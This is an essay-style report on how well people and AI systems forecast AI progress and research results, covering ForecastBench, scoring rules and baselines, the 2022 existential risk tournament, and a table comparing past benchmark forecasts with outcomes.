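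The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 of these questions, from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for always guessing the average effect in the other papers. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always guessing zero. Part of that error comes from chance variation in the studies, which nobody could predict. Removing it for the questions where Vivalt could do so lowers the figures to about 0.015 and 0.038. Five of the six models were also well calibrated, with between 75% and 83% of results falling inside their 80% ranges.

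Vivalt can't rule out that the models saw some results in training, but every model still beat the average-effect guess when up to half the papers were removed, starting with those that model had predicted best. The bigger limitation is that no people forecast the same questions, so the study does not show that Astra would beat a panel of economists. The study also covers only questions that closely matched a result, a small fraction of the 14,103 that the models originally drew from the plans.

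ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with people. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the best of them, built by the company Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, so a gap of the observed size could easily be luck. This does not show that the two forecast equally well. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

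The human forecasts in the comparison come from 39 superforecasters who answered once, in July 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems that answered later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these people worked largely alone and updated little, when superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair. A reader of the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, a 2025 report on the same benchmark, made the opposite objection, that it was unfair to compare one model with the median of a crowd. That objection is weaker now because Cassi's system also combines several models.

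ForecastBench's briefing for market questions includes a recent market price, so a system can score well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench's own test models with and without the price, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

Dominus then tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The test is a little harsher than it sounds, because ForecastBench scores entries against the market price on the day forecasts are due, which is ten days newer than the price it shows. About a quarter of the entries on the public leaderboard scored better than the older price, though that figure doesn't account for luck.

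The superforecasters also saw the market price. Their median and Cassi's system came closest to showing a real advantage over the market. Dominus argues that both should be tested without the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. That argument is good for the superforecasters, who were the human reference from the start, but weaker for Cassi, which the institute named because it was already leading on much of the same data. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster on LEAP had already warned that with enough attempts some system would pass the human mark by chance.

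Evidence from live tournaments on whether people forecast better than AI is mixed, and some of it is old. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by Metaculus, reports that its professional forecasters beat the best bots in all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, three times by a statistically significant margin. A later post on Astral Codex Ten says that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but it makes an exception for AI progress, which both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, a forecast the post lists as a failure.

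### What to pay people for

The best bots in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament cost about $1.40 a question to run, while LEAP's flat fee comes to about $30 a question for each expert. At those prices, every survey should include an AI forecast as a baseline, and organisers who want only a prediction for an ordinary economics trial may not need a large human panel.

The organisers could instead pay a few experts for improving on the AI forecast. If each expert receives a fixed fee plus an amount proportional to the AI's Brier loss minus her own, she still expects to earn the most by reporting what she believes, for the same reason as when a market's score is subtracted. She should answer before seeing the AI forecast, then again afterwards. The first answer records her own belief, and the second shows whether she can improve on the AI forecast. If she sees that forecast at the start, the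 organisers will have the same copying problem as ForecastBench, but with people.

Experts may already be using AI assistants to forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which access to an older assistant made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. Experts answering at home can use a newer one, so a survey of 50 economists could contain many lightly edited copies of one model's answer. Organisers can hardly ban AI use, but they can ask people whether they used it and compare their forecasts with the AI baseline.

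Human experts are still needed when the purpose is to find out what specialists believe. An AI forecast of METR's trial, however accurate, could not have shown that economists and machine learning researchers expected a large speedup. There is also a case for paying people to forecast AI progress, since AI systems don't have a good record of forecasting it. People don't either, so organisers should publish the individual forecasts as well as the median, in case an outlier is right.

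## Scoring the answers and judging what a miss shows

Suppose two forecasters, Ann and Ben, predict the highest score any AI model will reach on a benchmark within two years. Ann's 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles are 20, 35 and 55, and Ben's are 30, 50 and 80. The highest score turns out to be 70. The organisers average each forecaster's pinball loss over the three quantiles.

| Quantile | Ann's loss | Ben's loss |
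|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 × (70 − 20) = 5 | 0.1 × (70 − 30) = 4 |
| 50% | 0.5 × (70 − 35) = 17.5 | 0.5 × (70 − 50) = 10 |
| 90% | 0.9 × (70 − 55) = 13.5 | 0.1 × (80 − 70) = 1 |
| Mean | 12 | 5 |

Ben did better, mainly because of his 90% quantile, which accounts for 12.5 of the 21 points between their totals. Ann gave results above 55 only a 10% chance. One such miss doesn't prove she was overconfident, because even a well-calibrated forecaster will see one result in ten land above her 90% quantile. Five on 20 unrelated questions would be more suspicious, since a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about 4% of the time.

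The result also doesn't prove that Ben has better judgement. He and Ann would lose the same number of points at a result of 44, so Ann wins if the result is lower and Ben wins if it is higher. If it had been 40, Ann would have lost 2 points and Ben 3.3. From one question, the organisers learn only which side of 44 the result fell on, and a coin toss would have picked the right side half the time.

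### Comparing forecasters with a baseline

A loss of 5 could be good on a hard question and poor on an easy one, so organisers need a baseline forecast to compare it with. Suppose the record was 20 when Ann and Ben answered and had been 5 a year earlier. A no-change forecast puts all three quantiles at 20 and has a mean loss of 25. A straight-line trend adds 15 points a year, so after two years it puts all three at 50 and has a mean loss of 10. Ann beat the no-change forecast but not the trend, and Ben beat both.

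But there are several ways to extend a trend. A straight line would eventually pass 100%, so an analyst might extend the odds of solving a problem instead. The odds rose from 1:19 to 1:4 in a year, a factor of 4.75. Two more years at that rate give a score of 85, for a loss of 7.5. As with the scoring rule, organisers should fix the baseline before the result is known. Otherwise they can pick a baseline that makes the forecasters look good or bad.

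A dispute over Metaculus's record shows how much the assessment of a forecaster depends on the baseline. Critics had described its yes-or-no forecasts about AI as near chance. Metaculus replied with an analysis of 64 such questions, on which its community forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, while always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. On 88 questions about quantities, its continuous ranked probability score was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range.

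The forecasts clearly contained information, but both baselines are weak. Hardly anyone who knew the current value of a quantity would spread the probability evenly, and a no-change or trend forecast would have been harder to beat. A commenter also pointed out that the company was grading its own forecasts.

Metaculus's simulation is more useful. Metaculus assumed that the community forecast was perfectly calibrated and drew random outcomes for the 64 questions many times. The simulated score was worse than the actual score of 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so even a perfectly calibrated forecast could easily have done worse. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 50% chance has an expected loss of 0.25, compared with about 0.05 for a correct forecast of 5%. Organisers should therefore compare people only on questions that they all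 answered.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose every event in a tournament has a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster always says 50% and loses 0.25 each time. A second forecaster always says 60%, so she loses 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, or 0.26 on average. Her error adds only 0.01 to her average loss per question, but luck moves her loss on any one question by 0.10 either way.

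Over n independent questions, the standard deviation of her average loss is 0.10/√n. At 100 questions that is 0.01, which is also how much her error adds to her expected loss, so she has about a 16% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. At 400 questions, her chance is about 2%. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives the same figures for a forecaster who is ten points off.

More contestants make the problem worse. With 100 rivals who are each ten percentage points off in unrelated directions, at least one will almost certainly beat the perfect forecaster over 100 questions. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) contrasts this with sport, where the winner is relatively likely to be one of the best teams. A team that makes a mistake in a match loses points directly, but a small error in a probability barely changes a forecaster's expected score and may improve the actual score.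 This is a reason to distrust any forecasting title that rests on a single tournament.

These calculations assume independent questions. Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm cases of a strain of mpox, a viral disease, by a certain date. If the strain spreads, many of the answers will be yes, and if it doesn't, most will be no. The 15 questions therefore contain less information about skill than 15 unrelated ones, though more than one question would. Metaculus' *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* proposes giving each question in a related group of N a weight of

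log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1),

so that three related questions count as 1.5 independent ones. The formula is a rule of thumb, and Metaculus admits that the degree of correlation is often a matter of judgement. Even so, weighting moved one bot from 18th to 36th on a leaderboard, although it had answered more than 100 questions.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged superforecaster groups with expert groups, and participants debated and forecast again.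 The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on the 2024 and 2030 questions, to be paid after those dates.

By mid-2025 the organisers could settle 38 of the 172 questions. They published the scores that year, with a summary in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was not statistically significant. It was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles.

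The groups could still have differed in skill. With two groups of about 85 people, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.15 standard deviations, so a true gap of nearly half a standard deviation could have produced the same result. The small number of questions adds uncertainty. The forecaster in the example, who is ten points off, would beat a perfect one 27% of the time over 38 questions, even if the questions were all independent.

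The participants did better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, the difference between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. But individual participants did not beat either a no-change forecast or a simple extrapolation of the trend.

The institute attributes this partly to its questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Suppose a participant correctly gives a disaster a 3% chance. If it doesn't happen, her Brier loss is 0.0009, while a no-change forecast of 0% has a loss of 0. She will score worse than the baseline on every such question until a disaster occurs, when her loss is 0.94 and the baseline's is 1. So a baseline can outscore participants for years by ignoring rare risks, and its better score here is weak evidence that it forecasts such risks better.

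It is better evidence about slow-moving quantities. Direct air capture machines, which remove carbon dioxide from the air, captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. A forecaster who expected little progress would have done well on these questions and badly on the ones about AI.

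Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a forecaster from the middle of the field to about the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but it did not beat the trend forecast. A median cancels errors that differ from person to person, such as one participant's excessive optimism and another's excessive caution, but if most participants underestimate AI progress, the median will too.

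### Turning four AI results into evidence

The institute reported the probabilities that each group had given to four outcomes in AI. Three were results on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth was AI systems reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, which they did in July 2025.

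| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The last column is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability the experts gave to the outcome divided by the probability the superforecasters gave to it. To judge which group had the better picture of AI progress, a reader can multiply her starting odds in favour of the experts by this ratio. If she started at even odds, she would be at 3.7 to 1 in favour of the experts after the Olympiad result, or about 79%.

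Multiplying all four ratios gives far too high a figure, about 65 to 1, which would take her from even odds to more than 98%. Multiplying is valid only if each outcome would have been just as surprising to someone who already knew the others. But large language models produced all four results, and the same advances helped with several of them. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that in mid-2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had the best MMLU score and a version of GPT-4 with further training had the best MATH score. A superforecaster who had foreseen the MATH result would surely have given the MMLU result a probability above 7.2%.

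Suppose, as an extreme case, that everyone believed fast progress would bring all four outcomes and slow progress would bring none, and that the experts put the chance of fast progress at 25% and the superforecasters at 10%. The four outcomes together would then favour the experts by only 25% to 10%, or 2.5 to 1, because the second, third and fourth would add no evidence beyond the first.

The true ratio is probably between 2.5 to 1 and 65 to 1. Metaculus's formula gives each of four related questions a weight of 0.46, and raising each ratio to that power before multiplying them gives about 7 to 1. This is only a rough guide, because Metaculus designed the weights for comparing average scores, but it shows how much weaker the evidence is when the questions overlap.

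The benchmark ratios also seem to favor people who expected higher scores. Any exact score, such as 87.3%, is very unlikely in advance, so the published probabilities are presumably for a score at least as high as the actual one. People who expected higher scores therefore get credit for results that didn't occur. It would be better to compare the heights of the two groups' probability curves at the actual result. If both curves were bell-shaped and equally wide, the MATH ratio would fall from 2.3 to about 1.8, and the product of all four ratios from 65 to about 21. With Metaculus's weights, the product would be about 4.

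The Olympiad question may also favour the experts because of when it resolved. Participants forecast the year in which AI would win gold, and such a question can resolve in 2025 only if AI has won by then. Metaculus gives the example of 100 events that each have a 20% chance of happening within ten years. After one year, about two will have happened and none can have resolved to no, so someone who said 50% for every event will have a better score than someone who correctly said 20%. Scoring the forecast of a win by 2025 at the end of 2025, whether or not AI had won, avoids this problem. The MATH and MMLU questions were about 2024, so they aren't affected.

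The four outcomes favour the experts by perhaps a few to one, but they don't show whether the experts were good forecasters of AI. The experts gave these outcomes an average probability of 25%, and a forecaster who gave each one 60% would beat them by the same 65 to 1, before any correction. The experts' advantage may also reflect a general tendency to expect fast technological progress. They expected faster progress in hydrogen and carbon capture too, and there they were further from the truth than the superforecasters.

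Organisers could measure the overlap by asking for conditional forecasts. Each participant would give the probability of a high MMLU score, then give it again assuming the MATH record had reached a stated level. Multiplying this second probability by the participant's probability that MATH reaches that level gives the probability of both. Four outcomes would need only three extra answers from each person, and nobody would have to guess the weights afterwards.

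### Possible explanations of a miss

A forecast can miss because the forecaster's beliefs were wrong, because she misread the question, because the study's setting was unusual, or because the measurement was noisy.

Most readers assume a miss came from wrong beliefs, and the best way to check is to read the forecaster's written reasons. In July 2022 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, forecast the record score on the MATH benchmark for June 2023 and published his reasoning. The actual record, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, close to the median. When he reviewed his reasoning, he found that he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data, which raised the score. He had also overlooked that the next record-holder might train on less mathematical text than the last one, which probably lowered it. Because these omissions had opposite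 effects, his forecast was better than his reasoning, and the same omissions might not offset each other in another forecast.

Written reasons can also show whether a forecaster lacked a fact. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters' 95% quantile for the 2024 MATH score was 55%. Google's Minerva model had just raised the record from 7% to 50%, so they were allowing very little further progress in two years. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to predict Minerva, and suggests they may have run out of time. The experts may have done better only because they knew about Minerva before the round closed. Asking each forecaster what they thought the current record was would show whether a poor forecast came from not knowing the record or from misjudging progress.

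Organisers can check for misreading by asking forecasters to restate the question in their own words and by scoring the answers under each plausible reading. Shortly after Steinhardt's deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3% on MATH. One commenter saw nothing in the text of a Metaculus question that ruled out using code. Another replied that the test is meant to be taken without a calculator, and that someone had pointed this out in a comment in early 2022. A forecaster who allowed for code because she had missed that comment could look almost 15 points too optimistic.

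Sometimes the direction of the error rules out misreading as the cause. An expert in METR's survey who expected a 38% time saving but inverted the ratio of times would have answered 0.62 instead of 1.61, and METR would have recorded her as predicting a slowdown. This misreading would have made the experts look less optimistic than they were, so it can't explain why they expected such a large speedup.

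Organisers can check for an unusual setting by asking each expert to predict both the study's result and the result of the same study with more typical participants. If an expert gives nearly the same answer to both, she either ignored the setting or thought it made no difference. If her answers differ, the study tested only her prediction for the actual study. The stronger check is to run the study again in another setting and see whether the miss recurs.

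Comparing a miss with the standard error of the measurement shows whether noise could explain it. Suppose the benchmark in Ann and Ben's example has 50 problems, of which the best model solved 35. If those problems are a random sample of the kind that matters, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/50), or about 6.5 points. Ann's median was 35 points too low, more than five standard errors, so noise is unlikely to explain her miss. A forecast of 62% would have missed by 8 points, little more than one standard error, which is too small a difference to support much of a conclusion. When a small trial's result differs from a forecast by a similar number of standard errors, repeating the trial is more useful than asking the forecaster what went wrong.

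The tournament's AI misses are hard to explain by anything but wrong beliefs. The participants most likely underestimated how fast language models would improve. This would be one mistake that affected four forecasting questions, for the same reason that the four ratios overlap. Sampling noise is small because MATH and MMLU have thousands of test questions, and both groups are unlikely to have misread four different forecasting questions in the same direction. The best alternative explanation is that companies may train their models to do well on well-known tests, so that scores rise faster than general ability. But the participants had to predict the scores, and a good forecaster would have allowed for such training.

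Accurate forecasts can also come from inside information rather than good judgement. One participant wrote under Steinhardt's post that he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Another commenter replied that forecasting markets should welcome inside information. Apart from the confidentiality agreements, which a third commenter raised, that is reasonable if the goal is only to learn the answer, but it ruins the comparison if the goal is to measure judgement. If even a few experts had used leaked results, some of their advantage over the superforecasters would have come from access, and that part wouldn't carry over to questions on which nobody has inside information.

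### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The tournament's organisers hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose forecasts to trust on the distant ones. Discussion had changed few minds, so a correlation between accuracy and views on risk might have helped settle the two groups' disagreement about extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of several risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Neither people who see a high risk from AI nor people who dismiss it can claim that the best forecasters agree with them.

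The finding is weaker than it sounds, because a noisy measure of skill makes real correlations look smaller. Suppose true skill correlates at 0.3 with low estimates of risk, and skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in participants' scores, with luck accounting for the rest. The expected correlation between scores and low risk estimates is then 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. With 169 people, a correlation has to be about 0.15 to reach statistical significance, so the organisers would miss this one about half the time. To measure skill better, they would need more resolved questions, not just more participants.

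An overall score can also hide differences in accuracy between subjects. The experts did better on AI and worse on climate technology, and averaging the scores partly cancels these differences. Accuracy on AI questions alone might be more closely related to views on AI risk. As a group, the experts gave higher probabilities both to the four AI outcomes and to catastrophe. But four overlapping questions are far too few to rank individuals, and a person can expect very fast progress and still think it will end well.

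Skill at forecasting two years ahead may also not carry over to 80 years. The clearest evidence comes from language models rather than people. Merrill and colleagues had models forecast measles cases in US states in the years before the vaccine. The more capable models tended to be more accurate two weeks ahead (a rank correlation of 0.64) but less accurate 20 weeks ahead (−0.41) because, as in the strategy game, they extrapolated growth too far. Choosing models by their two-week scores would therefore have tended to select the less accurate ones at 20 weeks.

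Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned before the tournament that feedback on existential risk is slow and that good short-run substitutes are hard to find. Sarma and colleagues still list extending track records to distant questions as an open problem. They suggest tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, partly to find which early results predict later ones. These tournaments would help measure forecasters' skill, but testing any leading indicators will take several rounds of outcomes.

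Forecasters can also say in advance how a result would change their long-run views. In the post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano recorded that he gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Christiano wrote that success would perhaps raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, which doubles the odds. He had also put 4% on AI solving the contest's hardest problem in one of those years. An OpenAI model that reached gold in July 2025 scored 35 points out of 42, according to an announcement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison. Each problem is worth seven points, so a system can win gold without solving the hardest one. Because Christiano had written down both predictions, he could not later choose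 the one that suited him.

Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* did something similar just before the 2025 contest, separating results that would reveal something new from those that would only generate hype. Tournament organisers could ask every participant for such a statement. The answers would show whether two people who disagree about extinction also disagree about what a benchmark result means. If they do, resolving more benchmark questions will not settle their disagreement.

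The next large group of the tournament's questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't. The extinction question has the same imbalance. The median forecasts were 6% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters, so humanity's survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.05 to 1.

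## How forecasts of benchmark scores compared with results

In the 2021 Hypermind contest, commissioned by Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley, forecasters predicted the record scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025. Two were MATH and MMLU. The third, Something Something v2, tests whether a model recognises what is happening in a short video. The fourth, based on the CIFAR-10 image collection, tests whether a model can still classify images altered to fool it.

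Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool covering all four years, with larger payouts for later years. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) puts the number of participants at 60 to 70, so the average forecaster earned about $80 per benchmark. Hypermind typically pays by a proper scoring rule, but sharing a fixed pool can make forecasters compete, so the payments probably only approximated such a rule.

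The highest score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%, a level they had not expected until 2025. Their forecast for MMLU was also ten points too low, and the results on both benchmarks fell outside their 90% ranges. Their forecast for the video benchmark was much closer. They were slightly too optimistic about the benchmark of altered pictures, which was the only one of the four that measured a safety property.

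The size of the MATH miss depended heavily on timing. Google released Minerva, the model that set the new record, on the day the question resolved. If Google had released it a day later, the same forecast would have been about six points too high. Nobody in 2021 could have known on which side of the deadline such a jump would fall, but a good forecaster would have allowed for one. A commenter on Steinhardt's post gave a precedent from LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper. The forecasters' main fault was therefore that their ranges were too narrow.

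Forecasters with better pay and better software made the same error, so low pay and Hypermind's clumsy website, which limited how wide a forecast could be, might not fully explain the narrow ranges. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score with software that had no such limit. The 50.3% reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

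A year later, Hypermind's forecasters again underestimated progress, this time on MMLU. In July 2022 their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt said publicly that this looked too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models would give about 74%. OpenAI's GPT-4 then scored 86.4%. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that this result was well within the ranges forecast by both Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd. One participant in the contest suspected that Hypermind's charts of current scores had led poorly informed forecasters to make forecasts too close to those scores. He also wondered whether some forecasters had left year-old forecasts unchanged.

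### The AI Digest survey of 2025

In December 2024 the website AI Digest opened a survey about where AI would be at the end of 2025. It drew 421 respondents, mostly through posts on X and a newsletter. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, does not mention paying them. Nearly three-quarters of respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was not a cross-section of experts.

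The forecasters' median predictions were almost exact on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks where a score of 1 matches a human expert. They were seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software problems, and 20 points too low on Cybench, which uses tasks from professional hacking competitions. Epoch AI described the forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, as fairly close when the record was listed as 66.3%. The record was later corrected to 72.6%, which doubled the error to about 13 points.

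The near-perfect forecast on RE-Bench may also have been lucky. The result came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks the latest models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which weren't tested, might have scored higher.

The respondents did much worse on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the question, which gave a starting value of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would give about $22 billion from the newer figure. The outdated starting value thus accounts for about $6 billion of the $14 billion error, and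 faster growth than respondents expected accounts for the rest. Some respondents may have misread "annualised" as the total for the year, but only two of the 33 who explained their forecasts clearly made that mistake.

### The expert panel's questions, most of them still open

LEAP's questions about benchmark records at the end of 2026 are still open, but because a record can't fall, any forecast below the current record is already too low.

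In one question, the panel forecast the record score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming contest problems. The benchmark's creators keep adding problems. According to Inspect Evals' *LiveCodeBench-Pro*, the documentation for software that runs the test, users can choose between quarterly sets and between easy, medium and hard problems, so a score means little without the quarter and the difficulty. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert, answering in November and December 2025, expected a record of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on the hard problems from the third quarter of 2025, reaching the level forecast for 2030 about five years early.

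Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, gives a different figure in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He reports a score of 53% by the end of 2025 but doesn't name the quarter or the difficulty of the problems. According to a reader's comment below the institute's post, GPT-5.2 scored 33% by solving five of the 15 problems in the hard set. Eight out of 15 would be 53%, so Todd's figure may come from another model or another quarter's hard problems. It could also be a score on medium problems, because 53% was the best medium score in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, when no model could solve a hard problem. A hard-problem score is more likely, since Todd compares his figure with forecasts about hard problems. But only the 33% can be matched to a known set of problems, so it is the safer figure to use.

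Even that figure is based on very few problems. A model that solves 20% of such problems in the long run has a 16% chance of solving at least five in a set of 15, and about an even chance of doing so on at least one of four sets that size. The question resolves to the best score on any set, so luck can only raise the answer. The experts were probably too pessimistic, but by less than the 19-point gap suggests.

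The panel's forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon are closer to the results so far. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. METR measured the Mythos preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which is already above the public's forecast and 18 minutes below the experts'. The experts' forecast looks likely to be too low as well, because METR published that result with more than seven months of the year left.

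Murphy and colleagues found in 2025 that the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Todd reports a record of 94% by September 2026. He doesn't say whether that score is on the original problems, which the panel's rules require, or on the version corrected in June. If it is on the corrected version, the score on the original problems would have to be 19 points lower to fall to the experts' median.

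The table gives median forecasts, except for Hypermind's 2022 results, where it gives the contest's published point estimates.

| Forecasters | Payment | Forecast made | Question | Forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 60–70 people | Share of $5,000 per benchmark | Aug–Sept 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| Hypermind | As above | Aug–Sept 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
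| Hypermind | As above | Aug–Sept 2021 | Something Something v2, June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| Hypermind | As above | Aug–Sept 2021 | Altered CIFAR-10 pictures, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |
| Hypermind | As above | July 2022 | MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% | 13.9 points too low |
| AI Digest, 421 people | None reported | From Dec 2024 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low |
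| AI Digest | None reported | From Dec 2024 | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| AI Digest | None reported | From Dec 2024 | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points too high |
| AI Digest | None reported | From Dec 2024 | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points too low |
| AI Digest | None reported | From Dec 2024 | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
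| AI Digest | None reported | From Dec 2024 | Annualised revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16bn | $30.4bn | $14.4bn too low |
| LEAP experts | Fee and accuracy prizes | Nov–Dec 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), end of 2026 | 14% | **Open:** at least 33% | At least 19 points too low |
| LEAP experts | Fee and accuracy prizes | Apr–May 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | **Open:** 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 | Not yet known |
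| LEAP experts | Fee and accuracy prizes | Mid-2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | **Open:** 94% by Sept 2026, version unclear | Probably at least 19 points too low |

### Todd's tally

In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated how fast AI would progress. In his view, superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. He thinks only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and by just a little.

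Todd's choice of questions favours this conclusion, because several ask about the end of 2026 or later. By October, those forecasts could already have proved too low but not yet too high. Todd says his own median forecast for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may prove too optimistic. If it does, a tally made in January could count it as too high.

Todd says that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and that the figure was 5.7%. But the panel saw a starting value of 2%, which has since been revised to about 4.1%. If the 5.7% comes from the revised series, use grew by about 40%, while the forecasters had predicted that it would double. They would then have overestimated the growth in AI use, and their forecast of the level would have been too low only because the starting value was revised.

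The most striking miss in the tally is in mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to validate it, which could take years. Todd himself had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. The median expert in LEAP gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, a forecast with a Brier loss of only 0.16 if the proof holds. The two surveys asked about much the same achievement, but an early success makes a forecast of a single date look far worse than a probability of success by a distant deadline.

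Todd's ranking of the groups is also less certain than his overall finding. The panel's superforecasters expected slightly more progress on METR's 80% time horizon than its experts did, and expected it to reach eight hours in 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Todd's description of company leaders as "a little" too optimistic is generous, because by his rule something they promised within six months would happen in six to 18 months, up to three times as long as they said.

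Some forecasts were also too high. One account on X predicted a score of 75% by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, the record was 37.2%. The AI Digest respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

The fairest check counts only forecasts whose questions were fixed beforehand and whose dates have passed. The table has ten of these for benchmarks. Six were wrong by more than five points, and five of those six were too low. This supports Todd's main claim, with two reservations. The questions overlap, as the 2022 tournament's AI questions did. People also create benchmarks for skills they expect to improve, so a list of benchmarks will tend to leave out the skills AI is slowest to learn.

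### Why the forecasts were too low

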